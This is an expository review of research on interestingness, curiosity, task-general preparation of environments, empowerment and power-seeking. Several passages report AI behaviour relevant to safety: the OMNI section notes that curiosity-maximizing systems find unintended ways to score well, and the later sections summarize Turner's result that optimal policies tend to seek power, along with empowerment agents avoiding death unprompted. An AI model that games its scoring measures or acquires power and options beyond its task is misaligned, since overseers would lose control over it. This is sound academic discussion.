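Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested whether the pattern holds at realistic scales by running every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems. They ran about 120 million programs in a system of rewriting rules, 34 million in a row of cells that change according to their neighbors, and 2.3 billion in a language with eight instructions, for up to 100,000 steps each. In all three, recent progress predicted further progress, especially under the algorithmic prior, while the speed prior's penalty on long running times had a weaker effect than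 in the theory. These are good tests of the mathematics, but the outputs of tiny programs may not resemble the options a scientist or robot must choose between.

The real world may allow more continued discovery than any of the three priors. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that living things and the weather have regularities at many scales, so each discovery exposes new puzzles. A long record of steady progress, and not only the latest success, would then be a good sign of further progress. But they have not found a prior that favors such objects. In an earlier version of the paper, *Position* (2026), they also warn that data generated by AI systems may lack regularities at many scales. A system trained on such data could make some early progress and then find nothing more to learn.

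The reuse definition also relies on forecasts, but the result about recent progress doesn't directly apply to it. A tool's owner can keep finding new uses for it long after they have stopped learning anything from it.

### Asking a language model

*OMNI*, by Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, questions whether any formula for interestingness would work. It argues that when an algorithm maximizes a measure of novelty or curiosity, it tends to find ways of scoring well that nobody wanted. People can usually recognize an interesting task without being able to define one, and much of the writing that language models learn from shows what people find interesting or boring. *OMNI* therefore uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting.

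Their agent learned by practicing tasks chosen by a method with two parts. The first part tracked how often the agent succeeded at each task and favored tasks where that rate had recently changed, a measure called *learning progress*. The second part gave a language model a description of the environment and a list of tasks the agent could already do well, and asked which other tasks would be interesting. If the model rated a task as boring, the method cut that task's selection weight to a thousandth.

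The researchers tried this in three environments. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, in which they chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that they treated as impossible. BabyAI is a grid of small rooms with 1,364 tasks, each made of up to five instructions. AI2-THOR is a simulated kitchen with an infinite number of possible tasks, where GPT-4 proposed new ones and wrote the code to check whether the agent had done them. The table shows how many tasks the typical agent learned, as a median over ten runs:

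| Method of choosing tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | BabyAI | AI2-THOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and language model | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

The Crafter experiment mainly tested whether GPT-3 could filter out repetitive tasks. The researchers had decided which tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were mostly the same tasks with a different number. GPT-3 did almost as well as an ideal filter built for comparison. It also coped when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones, or the same tasks in other words. The experiment didn't test whether it could decide which of two unlike skills is more worthwhile. The kitchen comparison partly reflects which tasks were available, because the other two methods had to choose from randomly generated ones that were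 mostly too hard.

The first column of the table also fits the reuse definition. The agent guided by the language model rarely practiced the boring tasks, but it learned more tasks, including many of the boring ones. An agent that can collect one piece of wood is presumably close to being able to collect five. Several of the interesting tasks are also steps toward others, since the agent needs wood and stone to make better tools. So in Crafter, the tasks that people would call interesting often taught skills the agent could reuse.

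These models date from 2020 and 2023, and newer ones should be better judges. Zhang and colleagues still expected problems if a system trained hard to produce tasks that the model rated as interesting, because it would eventually find tasks that got high ratings without being interesting. They suggested correcting the model with fresh human ratings. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object more fundamentally that people and machines have different knowledge and learn in different ways, so what would teach a person something may teach a machine nothing. They add that language models have no special insight into what they themselves are about to learn.

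### Expanding what reusable parts can build

Momennejad and Raileanu's framework is the closest to the reuse definition. They call a new thing interesting if it expands what a system can build from its reusable parts. They object that novelty and learnability describe only a system's output. A series of artifacts could be both novel and learnable without showing whether the system had found any parts it could reuse.

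Momennejad and Raileanu propose choosing the parts by looking for the smallest set of functions that can reconstruct every successful solution the system has found. This is also compression, but of the system's solutions rather than everything it has seen. Learning how sawdust settles would not help, because no solution uses that knowledge. They consider a small set especially important when a system invents its own practice tasks, because it could otherwise accumulate functions that work only in made-up worlds.

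Beyond brevity, they ask whether a part found in one family of tasks turns up in the same role in a family with a different structure. For example, an agent that has learned to search, interact and verify on land could keep that sequence in an underwater world and replace walking with swimming. Their proposed Primitive Reuse Index would count how often a part appears across different families. This is close to breadth of use, but it leaves out how much effort the part saves each time.

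The framework is mostly a proposal, and the index is one of several measures that still need testing. The closest to direct evidence is a study by Lippl and colleagues (2026), which Momennejad and Raileanu describe. Lippl and colleagues identified operations, such as finding the nearest city, in the internal activity of a language model as it solved a route-planning puzzle. When they inserted the same activity while the model worked on a different kind of task, such as competition mathematics, its answers reliably showed the operation. This suggests that such operations exist and can move between tasks, but an operation can appear in an answer without improving it.

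### Five cases

The definitions are easier to compare on the same five examples. The first is static, an ordinary screen of random pixels. The second is trivia, a long catalog of tile patterns in a city's train stations, from which a reader gradually learns each architect's habits. The third is a proof technique, mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for the first one and showing that each case implies the next. The fourth is a tool, a bracket that fits one cabinet on one sloping wall. The fifth is a painting that many people admire.

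Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness for a series of artifacts, so each example in their column counts as part of a series. The language model column is a guess about how the model would answer.

| | Reuse | Novel and learnable | Compression progress | Language model | Expands what parts can build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | No | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Tile catalog | No | Yes, while harder patterns keep coming | Yes, until the reader knows the habits | Probably not | No |
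| Induction | Yes | Yes, if it helps to predict later proofs | Yes, if it shortens known proofs | Yes | Yes |
| Bracket | No, but possibly valuable | Only if it helps to predict later designs | Little, unless it teaches a new principle | Possibly | No |
| Painting | Only through techniques that others can use | Yes, if the painter's work keeps changing in ways a viewer can follow | Yes, while the viewer finds new patterns | Yes | Only if it introduces a reusable pattern |

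The definitions give the same answer for static and for induction, but they disagree about the tile catalog, so the catalog can help decide between them. The best argument for studying the catalog is that nobody knows which knowledge will turn out to be useful, as was the case with the laser. A learner that follows its own progress doesn't have to guess at applications, and it can start work in a world where it has no tasks.

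But there is much more to learn than anyone has time for. In the Crafter experiment, the agent that followed learning progress alone kept practicing slight variations, and it learned 9 of the 15 interesting tasks instead of 14. A reader who studies tiles has the same problem. This argument is strongest when some of the future tasks are known, because general learnability may be the only guide available when none are.

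Under the reuse definition, the bracket is useful but not interesting, because it helps with only one kind of task. This is true even when it is worth more to the carpenter than the ladder. Someone could object that a clever solution to a single problem can be fascinating. A defender can reply that the fascination comes from the idea behind the bracket, perhaps a new way to spread a load, which other designs could use. The idea is then a separate artifact with a much wider use than the bracket. This reply fails if people remain just as interested in clever devices after learning that nothing in them could work anywhere else.

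The painting is the hardest case for the reuse definition because most people who care about a painting don't care whether it helps them do anything. Compression progress explains part of the attraction, since a viewer may discover a pattern that no other picture has. It doesn't easily explain why people return for years to a painting they know well, unless they keep finding something new in it. A language model trained on what people write about art would probably count the painting as interesting without needing a theory. The best reason to use human judgment is that it can cover things people value but can't explain.

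A defender of reuse could add "give a visitor pleasure" to the list of tasks. The painting would then count as useful, but so would anything that anyone liked, so the definition would exclude very little. The painting would still help with only one kind of task. Poincaré's view that beauty and usefulness lead to the same choices doesn't help here, because he was writing about scientific facts, where a simple law can be both beautiful and useful.

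The definition is more plausible if it covers only things that a system makes or keeps for later work. A system that followed this definition would keep a new way of mixing colors, because other painters could use it, but would have no reason of its own to keep the painting. Its users would have to value the painting separately.

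## Are people curious about what will be useful for many tasks?

People become more curious about a subject when they expect knowledge of it to be useful. In most of the experiments below, how much they expect to learn also predicts their curiosity better than novelty does. There is much less evidence that they care how many tasks the knowledge will help with. They also sometimes go to a lot of trouble to find out things they will never use.

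The definition could be true of human curiosity in two ways. People might deliberately look for useful knowledge, or curiosity might exist because it tends to produce useful knowledge, whatever the curious person has in mind. Hunger works in the second way, since people eat because they are hungry, not because they have calculated how much energy they need. Someone who reads about volcanoes purely for pleasure is a counterexample to the first claim but not the second.

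### What a piece of knowledge is worth

Psychologists have long had evidence for two accounts of curiosity that seem to conflict. Young children play longer with new toys than with familiar ones, which suggests that novelty drives curiosity. But Kang and colleagues (2009) found that people were most curious about trivia questions they were moderately confident of answering, which suggests that people prefer something between the familiar and the unknown. In *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, Dubey and Griffiths (2020) tried to explain both results by working out what a learner ought to explore and then checking whether people behave that way.

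Suppose a learner will face some questions in the future and will earn a reward for each correct answer. Let pₖ be the probability that question k comes up, and cₖ the learner's confidence, meaning the probability of answering it correctly. The value of everything the learner knows is then

V = Σₖ pₖ × cₖ

This resembles the cost-saving formula, with p as the weight of a task and c as how well the learner can do it. The learner can't study everything, so the best choice is whatever raises V fastest. Dubey and Griffiths assume that confidence rises quickly at first and then levels off,

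c = 1 − e^(−γh)

where h is the number of times the learner has met the question and γ is how easy it is to learn. One more encounter then raises V at a rate of

Ω = p × γ × e^(−γh)

They propose that the feeling of curiosity roughly measures Ω. Static on a screen has a γ of zero, so it should arouse no curiosity.

Whether Ω favors novelty depends on p. If every question is equally likely to come up, Ω is highest for questions the learner has never met. But the things people have met often are usually the ones they will meet again. If p is proportional to h, then Ω is proportional to γhe^(−γh), which starts at zero, rises and then falls. It peaks when confidence is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. With γ = 0.5, the two cases look like this (the scale of each curiosity column is arbitrary, so only comparisons within a column mean anything):

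| Past encounters | Confidence | Curiosity if all questions are equally likely | Curiosity if familiar questions are likelier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 95% | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone in San Francisco, who is normally more curious about the local weather than the weather in Kakamega, a town in Kenya. If that person takes a job in Kakamega, past experience is no longer a guide to what they will need to know, and they become more curious about the unfamiliar town.

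### Trivia questions and locked boxes

To test this, Dubey and Griffiths recruited 303 people online and showed them 40 trivia questions. People first rated their confidence and curiosity for each question. One group then learned that a later quiz would favor questions they had felt confident about, and the other learned that it would pick questions at random. Both groups went through the questions again and could reveal any answer by waiting an extra 10 seconds. Finally, they took a quiz on 10 of the questions and could earn 8 cents for each correct answer.

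In the first stage, before anyone knew how the quiz would work, people in both groups were most curious when they were moderately confident, although the relationship was weak. In the second stage, the groups differed as predicted. People whose quiz favored familiar questions were most likely to reveal answers they were moderately sure of, while people whose quiz was random preferred the answers they were least sure of. For the random quiz, the fitted probability of revealing an answer fell by about 27 percentage points between no confidence and full confidence.

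A second experiment, with 209 people, used three games in which players had to find the sequence of arrow keys that unlocked a box. The sequences were one, three or six keys long. After a brief trial of each game, players had 30 practice guesses to divide among the games, and then a chance to win 25 cents on one of them. The table shows how they divided the guesses, on average:

| Condition | Easy game | Medium game | Hard game |
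| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short trial, bonus game chosen at random | 6.7 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Longer trial, bonus game chosen at random | 4.2 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Short trial, 80% chance that the bonus game is the hard one | 4.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

Both more experience and a greater chance of needing the hard game moved people toward it. An account based only on novelty or difficulty would not predict the second effect.

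The weakness of both experiments is that they paid a bonus for the quiz, so even someone with no curiosity would study whatever was likely to be on it. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately count any search for information as curiosity, whatever the motive. But if working for a bonus doesn't count, these results may show only that people prepare sensibly for tests.

### Usefulness without a bonus

Later experiments avoided this problem by not paying people for what they learned. In the first of three, *If it's important, then I'm curious* (Dubey, Griffiths and Lombrozo, 2022) asked 300 people to rate science questions from Reddit. People were more curious about answers they thought would be useful to themselves or to society. Each extra point of either kind of usefulness, on a seven-point scale, went with about 0.16 points more curiosity.

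A follow-up experiment tested whether usefulness was the cause. In it, 240 people read one article about fruit flies and one about rats. One article described how research on the animal could help medicine, and the other questioned whether such research had any medical benefit. Curiosity about the animal rose by 1.04 points after the favorable article and by 0.44 after the skeptical one. When people chose five more facts from a list of eight, they picked about three on the animal presented as useful and two on the other. However, the favorable article also made readers feel they understood the subject better, which may explain part of the effect.

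The third experiment dealt with this by giving each of 203 people one of three articles about fruit flies. The articles covered curious facts about the flies' reproduction, their importance to the environment, or their importance to medicine, and all three raised understanding by similar amounts. Only the environmental and medical articles raised curiosity significantly, and the medical one raised it most. The medical article was also the most surprising, though surprise accounted for only part of the difference. Because there was only one article of each kind, other differences in the writing could also have mattered. But no reader could do anything with the information about medical research, so preparing for a task doesn't explain why it made them more curious.

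### Learning, surprise and novelty

*A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2020) compared expected usefulness with a dozen other possible triggers of curiosity in three studies with 867 people. The studies used "why" questions that people had asked online, such as why ice cubes crackle in a drink. Each person rated how curious they were about eight questions, and also rated the questions for qualities such as novelty, surprise and how much the answer would teach them. The three best predictors of curiosity were whether people expected to learn something new, whether they thought there was something to be learned at all, and whether they expected the answer to be useful to them in the future.

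In the first study, people's ratings of how a question fitted with what they already knew, such as its novelty and surprise, explained 21% of the variation in their curiosity. Adding their expectations about the answer raised this to 51%. People also chose three answers to read, and adding expectations raised the explained variation in those choices only from 5% to 9%. Part of the larger gain may come from asking each person for all the ratings at once, since someone who likes a question may rate it highly on everything.

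The exception was when people saw unfamiliar photographs, such as two dogs on a snowy hill, with questions other viewers had asked about them. Novelty and surprise then predicted curiosity about explanations better than expected learning or usefulness did. Novelty may matter more when people first see something than when they wonder about a familiar thing like ice.

*Quantifying Curiosity* (Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo, 2020) calculated expected learning instead of asking people to rate it. People watched miners dig in one of two mines and find either gold or rocks. On 30% of turns, a bandit stole any gold and left rocks, so rocks could mean a poor mine or a theft. After each turn, people rated how curious they were about whether the bandit had come. If the miners found gold, people already knew he hadn't. If the miners found rocks in a mine that otherwise produced gold 70% of the time,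 the chance that the bandit had come was about 59%, so finding out would resolve people's uncertainty and help them judge the mine.

The researchers used a mathematical model of an ideal learner to calculate how much the answer would reduce each kind of uncertainty. In two experiments, with 101 and 99 people, this expected reduction explained 32.5% and 30% of the variation in curiosity. Adding surprise and the viewer's existing uncertainty about the mine raised those figures only to 33% and 31%. Uncertainty about the bandit and expected learning about the bandit were mathematically identical in this game, so the experiments can't show which of the two people responded to.

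Players never had to choose a mine, which suggests that people can be curious about what they will learn even when they have no immediate use for it. But the instructions described the goal as learning how to get as much gold as possible, and Liquin and colleagues acknowledge that players may have imagined making choices later.

Novelty and uncertainty are also easy to confuse. *Breaking down (and moving beyond) novelty as a trigger of curiosity* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2024) gives the example of someone who sees an unknown flag outside a neighbor's house. On the second day the flag is no longer new, but they still don't know what it stands for. If novelty drives curiosity, they should be less curious on the second day, and if uncertainty does, they should be equally curious. *Does repetition enhance curiosity to learn trivia question answers?* describes a similar test with trivia questions,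 some of which people saw twice before learning the answer. Curiosity about a repeated question stayed the same, which favors uncertainty. But when repeated and new questions appeared together, people were more curious about the new ones, so novelty still had some effect.

Other research is also divided. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) cites a review suggesting that people care more about how quickly their uncertainty falls than about the uncertainty itself, which is close to Schmidhuber's idea of compression progress. But *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which novelty best explained how people explored.

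### Knowledge that people don't expect to use

In an experiment by Lau and colleagues (2020), people risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick, though few of them probably planned to perform it. PsyPost reported on another experiment, in which people pumped up a balloon and wanted to know what they had missed by stopping when they did. The answer had no logical bearing on later rounds, but people who found they had missed a lot tended to pump more the next time. People also avoid information that would help them. Dubey and Griffiths mention studies in which many people chose not to learn their HIV status, even when finding out was free and took no extra effort.

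These cases are strong evidence against the claim that people always seek knowledge because they expect to use it. They are weaker evidence against the claim that curiosity exists because it is useful, since a drive that is useful on the whole can sometimes lead people to seek things that aren't. Dubey and Griffiths compare British detective shows to donuts. A taste for sugar and fat helped people survive when such food was rare, and now makes them want donuts. Knowing who had committed a murder among one's friends would likewise be very important, and a well-acted murder mystery imitates that situation.

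This explanation is plausible, but it can be made to fit almost any case. If someone is curious about a useless fact, a defender can always say that the person's brain overestimated the chance of needing it. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure that estimate separately from curiosity, as the studies of perceived usefulness did.

A simulation study gives some support of a different kind to the claim about why curiosity exists. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents exploring artificial environments. They tested six drives, including novelty, surprise and information gain, which is how much an observation changes the agent's picture of the world. Information gain was usually best for finding every location and learning an accurate map, while novelty was best for visiting all locations evenly. Agents that combined novelty and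 information gain came close to the best result on all three measures. They also collected outside rewards very well, although neither drive takes usefulness into account.

So a learner can acquire useful knowledge without looking for it. Gruaz and colleagues also found that the ranking of the drives depended heavily on the environment, which may be why different experiments with people have supported novelty, surprise, information gain or learning progress. But a simulation can show only that a drive would have been useful, not that human curiosity evolved for that reason.

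### Many tasks or one important task?

None of the results about usefulness shows that people prefer knowledge with many different uses. A cure for one disease could make fruit flies seem very useful. In Dubey and Griffiths's model, a question that will come up a hundred times in the same job simply has a high p, and learning one answer never helps with another question. They note that the model could be extended to cases where it does. Studying item k would then raise V at a rate of

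Σⱼ pⱼ × dcⱼ/dhₖ

where the sum runs over every question j that the item helps to answer. A principle that helped a little with fifty questions could then arouse more curiosity than the complete answer to one. This version would be very close to the reuse definition, but the experiments used unrelated trivia questions and separate games, so they didn't test it.

The most direct evidence on breadth comes from Liquin and Lombrozo's three studies of "why" questions. People rated whether each answer would apply only to the thing in question or also to similar cases. In the first study, they were more curious about answers they expected to be broad, but expected breadth didn't predict which answers they chose to read. In all three studies, expected breadth didn't help predict curiosity once the analysis included the other ratings.

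This is evidence against a separate taste for breadth, but people may still value breadth because it makes knowledge more useful. Someone who judges that an answer will be useful may already have counted its many applications, so the rating for breadth would explain nothing further. The cost-saving formula doesn't count breadth separately either. The question was also about "similar cases", which is a much weaker idea than different tasks. An explanation of why ice crackles applies to every cold drink, but it may not help with anything else.

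In a 2025 talk at the CISE conference, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot described a preference that may be closer to a preference for breadth. Sharot treats a person's knowledge as a network of concepts, which works best when it has tight clusters of related ideas and a few long-range links between them. The clusters help people categorize things, and the links let them apply ideas from one field in another. She reported that people intuitively value information that improves this structure, and that they weigh this along with how well the information can guide their actions and how it will make them feel.

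## What is lost when an environment is prepared for every task instead of one?

An environment prepared for every task is usually worse for any one of them than an environment prepared for that task alone. A carpenter who makes only chairs can fix the saw and clamps in the best positions for making chair legs, but a carpenter who takes any job has to leave room for doors and cabinets. The *loss from generality* is how much worse a task goes in the environment prepared for everything. It falls to zero when the preparations for different tasks don't interfere with each other. Even when the loss is large, preparing for every task may be worthwhile, because people often have to prepare before they know what the task will be.

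### A workshop for three kinds of job

Let x be one arrangement of the workshop, c(t | x) the cost of doing task t in it, and w(t) the share of jobs that are of that kind. The best general arrangement is the one with the lowest average cost. That average can never be lower than it would be if the workshop were always in the best arrangement for the job at hand:

minₓ Σₜ w(t) × c(t | x) ≥ Σₜ w(t) × minₓ c(t | x)

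On each task, any arrangement costs at least as much as the best arrangement for that task. If we multiply each cost by its task's weight and add up, the total for any arrangement, including the best general one, is therefore at least the total from using the best arrangement for each task. The two totals are equal only if a single arrangement is best for every task that comes up.

Suppose a workshop makes chairs, doors and cabinets. If it is set up for chairs, a chair takes 2 hours, and a door or a cabinet takes 10. In a general layout, every job takes 5 hours, so each chair takes 3 hours longer than it would in the workshop set up for chairs.

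If chairs make up a share p of the jobs, the chair layout takes 2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p hours on average. It is faster overall when this average is less than 5 hours, which happens when chairs make up more than 62.5% of the jobs.

The carpenter could also rearrange the workshop before every job. If doors and cabinets also take 2 hours in layouts of their own, each job then takes 2 hours plus the time spent moving things. This beats the general layout as long as rearranging takes under 3 hours. The table shows average hours per job if it takes 2:

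| Share of chairs | Chair layout | General layout | Rearranging before every job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-third | 7.3 | 5 | 4 |
| 62.5% | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 | 4 |

A carpenter doesn't need to rearrange the workshop when the next job is the same kind as the last. If the three kinds of job are equally common and arrive in random order, only two jobs in three require rearranging, on average, and the limit rises from 3 hours to 4.5. If jobs come in batches of ten, it rises to 30 hours. The general layout is therefore most useful when the kind of job changes often and rearranging the workshop takes a long time.

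The general layout is also safer when the carpenter is unsure how common each job will be. A carpenter who expects 70% of the jobs to be chairs would expect the chair layout to save an average of 0.6 hours per job, but if only half turn out to be chairs, it adds an average of one hour per job. And if a customer needs a door within six hours, the carpenter can't make it in time with the chair layout, however common chairs are.

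### When generality costs nothing

The three-hour loss on a chair comes from crowding, because the saw can stand in only one place. Small tools in a drawer hardly crowd each other. If adding a tool never slows down any task, a workshop with every tool is at least as good for making chairs, doors or cabinets as a workshop with only the tools for that one task. One arrangement is then best for every task, so preparing for all of them loses nothing.

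A large machine, however, can speed up one task and slow down another. A band saw that saves an hour on every chair might block the only space where a door can lie flat, and so add an hour to every door. In the formula for an artifact's value, the saving on doors would be negative.

Computer files come close to the ideal case, since a new program doesn't displace the old ones. But somebody still has to find the right one. If each stored program added 10 seconds of searching to every job, 1,000 programs would add nearly 2.8 hours to each job, almost as much as the carpenter lost on a chair. A good index would remove most of that searching, although somebody would have to make it.

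### Leaving a house ready for the next task

Gregory Stein's group at George Mason University has measured what a robot gains by preparing its surroundings for tasks it doesn't yet know about. *Anticipatory Planning* (Dhakal, Talukder and Stein, 2023) uses the example of a household robot that has to clear a plate off the dining table. Putting the plate on the desk is quickest, but the desk is then in use, and washing the plate will take longer if that is the next task. Taking it to the kitchen sink takes longer at first but saves time later.

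The group assumes that each environment has a distribution of tasks, and that P(τ) is the probability that the next task is τ. If V(τ, s) is the cost of doing that task when the environment is in state s, the expected cost of the next task is

V_next(s) = Σ P(τ) × V(τ, s)

V_next is the same quantity as the workshop's average cost. An ordinary planner minimizes only the cost of its current task, while an *anticipatory* planner minimizes that cost plus V_next for the state it will leave behind. If the robot has no task yet, it can look for the state with the lowest V_next, which the researchers call *preparation*. Computing the exact average would mean solving every possible task for every possible state, so the planner estimates it with a neural network and looks only one task ahead.

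The researchers tested this in simulation. The first experiments used colored blocks in a flat world. Talukder, Arnob and Stein (2024), in *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments*, moved on to 500 homes, with 20 tasks in each, and 500 restaurants, with 40 tasks in each. In Dhakal, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning*, a robot had to reach one of ten objects, sometimes by moving others out of the way. The table shows the average cost per task, and the units differ between columns:

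| Method | Blocks | Homes | Restaurants | Reaching objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary planning | 827.8 | 260.1 | 1,139.1 | 56.1 |
| Anticipatory planning | 785.1 | 246.1 | 780.6 | 37.8 |
| Preparation, then ordinary planning | 779.0 | 155.7 | 727.9 | 9.5 |
| Preparation, then anticipatory planning | 735.9 | 154.5 | 654.7 | 9.5 |

Preparation followed by anticipatory planning saved 11% with the blocks, about 41% in homes, 43% in restaurants and 83% in the object-reaching world. Anticipatory planning without preparation helped much more in restaurants than in homes. The home tasks only involved moving things, while the restaurant tasks included washing, filling and serving. For example, a restaurant robot asked for water could clean and fill a whole jar instead of one cup, so later requests took less work.

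In the object-reaching world, most of the conflict between tasks disappears. The prepared layouts tended to look like rings, and the robot could usually reach every object without moving another, so anticipation added nothing once the layout was prepared. A cabinet with three mugs, three bottles and three bowls was harder to prepare for every request, and preparation saved only 22.3%. This is probably because objects in a cabinet stand behind one another, so making the mugs easy to reach can make the bowls harder to reach.

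These savings don't account for the effort of preparing, which the researchers leave out because the robot prepares when it has nothing else to do. In the table, preparation and anticipation together saved about 106 units per task in a home, or about 2,100 over the 20 tasks. If preparing the home took more effort than those 2,100 units, it would be worthwhile only over a longer series of tasks.

The experiments also started from random arrangements, so part of the benefit came from clearing up a mess. Talukder and colleagues found that about 80% of tasks took less effort after preparation and roughly a fifth did not. This is some evidence that preparing for every task leaves some tasks worse off. But they compared the prepared room with an unprepared one. To measure what is lost by preparing for every task, researchers would have to compare the prepared room with one arranged for a single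 task.

### Sharing a kitchen

The choice is harder when the tasks belong to different robots. *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) simulated a restaurant where only the cook could use the stove, only the cleaner could wash dishes and only the server could serve meals. Its planner added up the expected effort of the next task for every robot, so that the cleaner's plan would also depend on what the cook and the server might have to do.

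When the cleaner robot worked alone, it left a dirty bowl unwashed on the nearest counter. With a cook in the kitchen, it washed the bowl and put it in a cabinet near the stove. With a server present, it put the clean bowl on a cart near the server. When all three robots worked together, it left the clean bowl at the sink, a compromise that suited them all reasonably well.

Planning for all three robots reduced the average time per task from 377 seconds to 299, compared with 321 seconds when the planner considered only the acting robot's future tasks. In a home with two robots that had different duties but the same abilities, planning for both saved 10.4% compared with ordinary planning.

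The benefit was larger when fixing problems later took more time. A robot that couldn't deal with an object, such as a cook with a dirty pan, could ask an idle robot for help. When asking for help added no time, planning for everyone had no advantage over planning for oneself, at 246 and 244 seconds per task. When each request added 300 seconds, planning for everyone took 352 seconds and planning for oneself took 399. Similarly, a general workshop layout helps a carpenter little if rearranging everything takes no effort.

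In another test, the cleaner had no tasks of its own. After every two tasks by the cook or the server, it could spend up to 100 seconds getting the kitchen ready. This reduced the average time per task from 507 seconds to 263. It isn't clear whether the 263 seconds include the cleaner's time, but adding it would bring the average to at most 313. Part of the saving may come simply from having a third robot that can wash dishes.

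All these planners need access to the task distribution, at least during training. In the homes and restaurants, the test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, and Talukder and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot may face new kinds of tasks. A general environment is harder to prepare when nobody can list the tasks.

### Counting what an agent could do

*Empowerment* is a way to compare environments without a list of tasks. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define it as

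E = max I(S′; A)

where A is the agent's action, or a whole sequence of actions, and S′ is what its sensors show afterward. I(S′; A) is the *mutual information* between them, the number of bits that knowing the action reveals about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whatever it actually does.

If the world has no randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. An agent that can step north, south, east or west on an open floor can reach four places in one move, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a wall blocks two of those moves, the agent can reach only three places, counting the one where it stays when blocked, and its empowerment falls to about 1.6 bits. A button that switches a television to a random channel adds very little, because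 the agent can't choose the channel.

Counting results in this way treats each one as a separate, equally important task that the agent either can or can't do within its time limit. Empowerment is therefore a kind of breadth of use, in which tasks are distinct if their results produce different sensor readings. It doesn't measure how useful each task is, so a staircase to a bare ledge counts as much as one to a store of food if both make the same number of new places reachable.

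Salge and colleagues put agents in a small world of blocks, similar to Minecraft, where they could move around and pick up or place earth. An agent's only goal was to be able to reach as many different places as possible. Before each move, it tried 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions in a perfect simulation of the world, counted how many different places it ended up in, and chose the move that led to the highest count.

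What the agents built depended on their bodies. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the earth to make staircases. A flying agent removed the blocks in the middle of the world, since they only got in its way. An agent that could neither fly nor climb usually left everything alone, because digging a hole would have trapped it.

The researchers then estimated how much empowerment each world would give an agent with a different body. The world that the climber had rebuilt generally suited the climber better than the flyer, and the flyer's world suited the flyer better. So a place with many options for one agent can have few for another, even when nobody has prepared it for a particular task. Salge and colleagues didn't have an agent build one world for all three bodies, so the experiment doesn't measure how much empowerment each body would lose in a shared world.

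In another world, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the land. The agent usually picked up a block of earth, placed it over the lava and crossed. Each step simply increased the number of places it could reach, though it looked as if the agent had planned to build a bridge. When lava spread across the ground in a third experiment, agents escaped by building small islands, digging covered tunnels or stopping the flow with dams and trenches. None died in about 50 trials. A dead agent can't influence anything, so avoiding death needed no separate reward.

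These agents had a perfect model of a tiny world, which makes counting options much easier than it would be in a real house. The measure is also flawed because it counted all the places that the agent without wings or climbing ability could reach by digging down, even though that agent could never have climbed back out. Salge and colleagues mention a variant, *sustainable empowerment*, that counts only places from which the agent can return.

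### The average value of a starting point

Another way to avoid choosing one task is to average over many possible goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues did this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), where they defined the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The reward function R assigns a reward to each state, and E is the average over a distribution of such functions. V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect under R from s onward. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

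Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with n rooms and can enter one and stay there forever. Each room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The agent will choose the best room, so the hallway's power is the expected value of the highest of n random numbers, which is n/(n + 1). With one room the power is 0.5, with three it is 0.75, and with ten it is about 0.91. Each added room raises the power, but by less than the one before.

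This is close to the expected cost that Stein's group uses, with rewards in place of costs, and it has the same limitation. The hallway may have the highest average, but an agent that wants to be in the kitchen would do better to start there. The step from the hallway to the kitchen is what the agent loses by starting in a place chosen for every goal. The measure also assumes the agent learns its goal and then acts perfectly, but an agent that is bad at choosing rooms would gain less from having ten of them.

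Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it best to move toward states that keep more options open. This is a mathematical version of an older argument that very different final goals require some of the same intermediate ones. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) traces that argument to Omohundro and Bostrom, and gives the example of superconducting cables. Nobody values conductivity for itself, but almost any society would want the cables because nearly everything people do needs energy.

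### Is it enough to keep options open?

Some people go further and argue that empowerment is almost the only thing worth pursuing in the long run. A person who doesn't know what they will want in thirty years can still be fairly sure that health, money, skills and friends will help them get it. The further away the goal, the less its details affect what the person should do today. On this view, an agent could help people without a detailed account of everything they value, as long as it left them better able to get whatever they chose.

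One problem is that people eventually have to use their options. A carpenter who builds a chair uses up wood that could have become a door. If the carpenter cared only about how many projects were possible, they would keep buying wood and improving the workshop and never make anything. Empowerment could be limited to the distant future, with ordinary goals guiding what happens sooner, but then somebody would have to choose those goals and decide when to stop saving, which again requires a list of tasks.

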